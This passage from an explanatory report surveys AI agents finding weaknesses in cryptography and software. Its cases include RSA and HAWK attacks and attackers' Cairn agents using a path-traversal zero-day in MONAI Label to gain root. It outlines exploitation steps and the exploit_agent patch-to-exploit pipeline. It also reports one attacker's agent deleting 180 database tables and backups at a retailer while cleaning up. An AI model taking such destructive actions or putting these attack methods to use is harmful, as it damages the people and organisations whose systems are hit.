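In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys, which are now used mainly in old systems. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to forge signatures and a cheaper way to factor keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

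The forgery is still hard. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that one forgery takes four billion queries and that computing costs fell by a factor of 3.5. At 1,000 queries a second, four billion would take 46 days. These are new attacks on a system that experts have studied since the 1970s, so they are evidence of invention, but as with Shared-Parser Confusion, agents and specialists produced the result together.

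Two factoring records from September 2026 are impressive for a different reason. The RSA numbers are public factoring challenges, each the product of two large primes. The record had stood at 829 bits since February 2020. On 3 September, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, published a 130-digit factor of RSA-260, which has 862 bits. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* describes the excitement and confusion that followed. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

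Neither record required a new way of factoring. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to some 1,100 GPUs running continuously. Many of the GPUs used would otherwise have been idle. The agents made a known attack more practical, though Ivezic explains that 2048-bit keys are still out of reach for non-quantum computers.

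### A symmetry that the experts had missed

Stronger evidence that a model can invent an attack came in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes new attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One targets HAWK, a method for signing documents that was designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a NIST competition for new standards and was not yet protecting real systems.

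Anthropic's Mythos model found an attack on the cryptographic algorithm HAWK in 60 hours, for $100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had noticed, although experts had examined the algorithm for more than two years. One agent tried to dismiss the idea as infeasible, but a second worked out how to use it. The attack halves the effective size of a key, so HAWK would need keys twice as large for the same security. This removes much of HAWK's appeal, according to *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost*.

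The human contribution was quite different from Kettle's. The researcher who ran the agents had a background in theoretical computer science but little relevant expertise in cryptography. Willison (2026) quotes some of the researcher's messages, which mostly urge the model to aim higher. In one, the researcher complains that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". Kettle had also needed to tell a model to think bigger, but with HAWK the mathematical idea seems to have come from the agents, while the researcher supplied ambition and persistence.

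The other July result improves an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data with a shared key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptanalysts often study versions with fewer rounds. The cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) stresses that the HAWK and AES results differ greatly in quality, so they should not count as two equal examples of invention.

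On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Earlier evidence concerned candidates and weakened versions rather than cryptography in everyday use. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, and both companies are hurrying to replace the affected methods in their own systems by mid-2027.

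The companies and the US government say there is no immediate threat to the public. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US agencies had already told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption, without saying that any particular method was broken. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The companies will not publish their methods, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much of the discovery came from the models and how much from the people testing them.

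## Have attackers' agents found unknown flaws in real operations?

Most of the discoveries described so far came from researchers who wanted the flaws fixed. On 20 November 2026, Amazon's threat intelligence team reported that an attacker's agents had found a zero-day on their own and used it to break into a university's server.

### One goal and a list of addresses

Amazon learned about the campaign on 10 September, when its investigators found a control panel on a server that the attacker had left open to the internet without a password. The panel was for Cairn, an open-source framework for penetration-testing agents. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, reports that it showed the operation's history, including the operator's prompts. The operator had given the agents addresses at universities in East Asia and a single goal, to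 "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a machine. The agents then planned the attacks and adjusted them without the operator choosing each step.

Eyal Sela of Gambit Security, who has studied another attacker's use of Cairn, told Greig that Cairn is a general-purpose tool with no built-in structure for cybersecurity. So the ideas for what to try probably came mainly from the model, rather than from a prepared list of tests in Cairn.

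The campaign began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours. Most of it failed, as KBY Technologies' *Amazon* describes in detail. The agents spent about 16 hours and 148 steps on a university's Redis database, which accepted connections without a password. They tried known ways of taking over the server through Redis, and tried Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021, against another service on the same machine. They also used a weakness in a neighbouring database to map part of the internal network, then guessed passwords for other services. None of this gave them shell access.

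The agents tried to log in to a university's GPU server as real people. They collected about 80 usernames from faculty pages, laboratory websites and academic papers. They then tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords in just over six hours, but none worked.

The third target ran MONAI Label, an open-source program that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models. The agents mapped its interface and found an upload feature that took a file name from the user. They tried path traversal through that file name, and it worked. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents went from mapping the application to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes.

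### A textbook test and an unknown flaw

The flaw is almost the same as the one in the upload form from the first section. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that MONAI Label did not check whether a user-supplied file identifier would keep the upload inside its storage folder. The program requires no login by default, so anyone who could reach the server over a network could upload a file outside that folder.

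The agents' steps closely matched OWASP's standard test for path traversal, and an experienced tester would have thought of every one. The flaw they found was still a zero-day, because nobody had reported it. It was a new instance of a very old class of vulnerability, like the ComfyUI flaw that GPT-5.5 found in a controlled test.

The agents spent many hours applying documented techniques to a database with no password, without success, then found a flaw that was on no public list within minutes. So an unknown flaw can be much easier to find than a known weakness is to exploit. MONAI Label is also the kind of specialised software Ptacek had in mind when he argued that a lack of expert attention protected many products. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, wonders whether programs that laboratories install themselves go unnoticed by a university's central IT staff.

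The agents took control of the server in a later session, not during the 11 minutes, as Reed points out in correcting a headline that said otherwise. They used the flaw to plant a file that the programming language Python runs automatically whenever it starts. They then used MONAI Label's training feature to start a new Python process, which ran the file and connected back to the attacker as root, the account with full control of the machine. This step depended on what the program could do and which account it ran under, so the same attack might achieve less on another server.

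In another session, the operator gave the agents a connection into a second university's network, which ran the same software. Amazon believes the agents used the same method to break in but has not confirmed it.

### Who has confirmed what

Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, because it found no earlier fix, advisory or mention of it.

MONAI Label's maintainers also confirmed the flaw. They merged a fix into the source code on 19 October and released a corrected version on 22 November, 73 days after Amazon found the attacker's server. Reed notes that Amazon's report does not name the product, but the maintainers credit Amazon's disclosure account in their advisory. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-133968 and has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

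CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 November. According to Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026), US federal civilian agencies had until 26 November to deal with it. CISA did not say whose attacks the entry was based on, and its separate assessment on the CVE record still listed no exploitation. The catalogue entry officially supports the claim that attackers used the flaw, but the account of how the agents found it comes only from Amazon.

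Amazon is less sure who was responsible. It has moderate confidence that the attacker had links to China, based on prompts in Simplified Chinese, the server's time settings and the choice of targets. Reed considers the choice of targets the best clue, because anyone can fake the other two.

### An exploit with an invented severity score

Six months earlier, in May, Google had disclosed the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminal groups were working together and planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. Google did not name the target, a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser.

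This was the logic flaw mentioned earlier, which let an attacker with a valid username and password get past two-factor authentication, the second check that follows a password. A developer had written an assumption about what to trust into the code, which created an exception to the rule that everyone must pass the second check.

Google has "high confidence" that the attackers used a model to help both find the flaw and build the exploit, though it does not believe the model was its own Gemini. Its published evidence comes from the exploit, a Python script with long, tutorial-like notes, detailed help menus and an unusually tidy layout. The script also includes a severity score for the flaw that the model seems to have made up.

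The script's style is good evidence that a model wrote it, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have noticed the exception and then asked a model to write the script. Models may be good at spotting such exceptions, as Google argues, but skilled people can too. Even if a model did find this one, the script does not show whether an agent searched alone or a person guided the model for weeks. The Cairn history is much stronger evidence on both points.

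The criminals may never have used the exploit successfully. Google reported the flaw to the developers, who patched it. Google thinks this may have stopped the planned campaign. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the attackers' mistakes in implementing the exploit probably hindered them.

Google also saw attackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude Code that condenses more than 85,000 vulnerabilities reported to the Chinese platform WooYun between 2010 and 2016. These examples help the model search for unknown flaws by steering it towards logic errors it might otherwise overlook, but Google does not link any zero-day to the add-on. A North Korean group focused on known flaws instead, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published CVEs and check exploits for them.

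### Exploits made from patches

On 16 November, four days before Amazon's announcement, Google Threat Intelligence Group published another report on attackers' use of AI. Its main case was a framework called exploit_agent, which Google had found on an attacker's exposed server. Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*, describes how it worked:

1. It watched popular web applications for security updates.
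2. It compared the code before and after each patch to work out what the patch repaired.
3. It wrote an exploit for the flaw.
4. It launched the exploit automatically.

Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the framework did this with no human in the loop. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that it was used in real attacks.

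The flaws in this case were N-days, although Faisal introduces it as an example of agents "finding software flaws". Each patch showed the system which code had been wrong, so the system had almost no searching to do, like an agent at level 3 of CyberGym.

Writing the exploit can still be difficult, as laboratory tests on Firefox and Windows patches showed. It may also do more harm than discovering a new flaw, because every unpatched server is a possible target. According to Faisal, automation leaves owners only hours to install a patch. A framework like this could be adapted to find new flaws by using each patch to search for variants elsewhere, as Big Sleep did, but Faisal does not mention exploit_agent being used this way.

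Attackers' agents can do a lot of work without finding unknown flaws. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* describes an investigation by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, into an attacker who used the Chinese model DeepSeek. The system searched for servers running software versions with known flaws, found three and tried to exploit them. Unit 42 estimated that the system selected targets in minutes, a task that would have taken hundreds of hours by hand. Apart from the attempted break-in, this is close to what a scanner does when it checks software versions against a list of known flaws.

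Reed also describes a second operator of Cairn, who was after money and has no known connection to the attacks on universities. This operator used Cairn and other agents to attack online retailers, compromising at least 27 companies to some degree and stealing more than 600,000 card records from two of them. While cleaning up after itself, an agent deleted 180 database tables at a bicycle retailer, including its backups. Reed's account does not mention a zero-day.

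### How much can incidents show?

The MONAI Label case has an advantage over nearly every test of agents, because no researcher had planted a flaw, confirmed that one existed or told the agents which class of flaw to look for. Amazon found no earlier public mention of the flaw, so the model is unlikely to have learned about it in training. The goal also provided a reliable test of success, because an agent that can run commands on somebody else's server has certainly broken in.

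But a break-in lacks the controls of an experiment. No human attacker tried the same servers under the same conditions, and nobody knows how many flaws those servers contained. So the one success among the three targets Amazon described can't be turned into a success rate. The operator also made some of the important decisions by choosing the universities and the goal.

The companies that report these incidents often sell protection against them. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announces the November findings and promotes Google's AI defence product on the same page, and Amazon sells security services too. This is a reason to be wary of dramatic language and of which cases they choose to report, though it does not make the technical details false. Amazon reported its attacker's failures at length, which a company trying only to frighten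 customers might have left out. Still, a day after Amazon's report, KBY Technologies had seen no independent analysis of the Cairn server.

Undetected attacks are a larger problem. Amazon and Google learned about these two frameworks because the operators had left servers exposed, and more careful operators would leave less evidence. One known case would suggest about 50 in total if one operation in 50 is exposed this way, but about two if half are. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so the known cases set only a minimum for how common such discoveries are. The careless operators may also be less skilled than the ones who stay hidden.

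Even a detected attack may not reveal who found the flaw. Amazon runs decoy servers that record what attackers send them. CJ Moses, who wrote the company's report on Cairn, has described two very different results from them. In one case, in October and early November, the decoys captured requests from agents running on another framework, ARTEX. The requests included the agents' working memory from real campaigns, which made the use of AI obvious.

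The other result was much harder to interpret. Moses reports that on 17 October, four days before PHP released its patches, a decoy recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws. It came from an anonymous commercial network. The sender might have found the flaws with an agent, found them by hand or learned about them from a leak, and the recorded request could look the same in each case. Agents may therefore have found the flaws used in some attacks that investigators have classed as ordinary zero-days.
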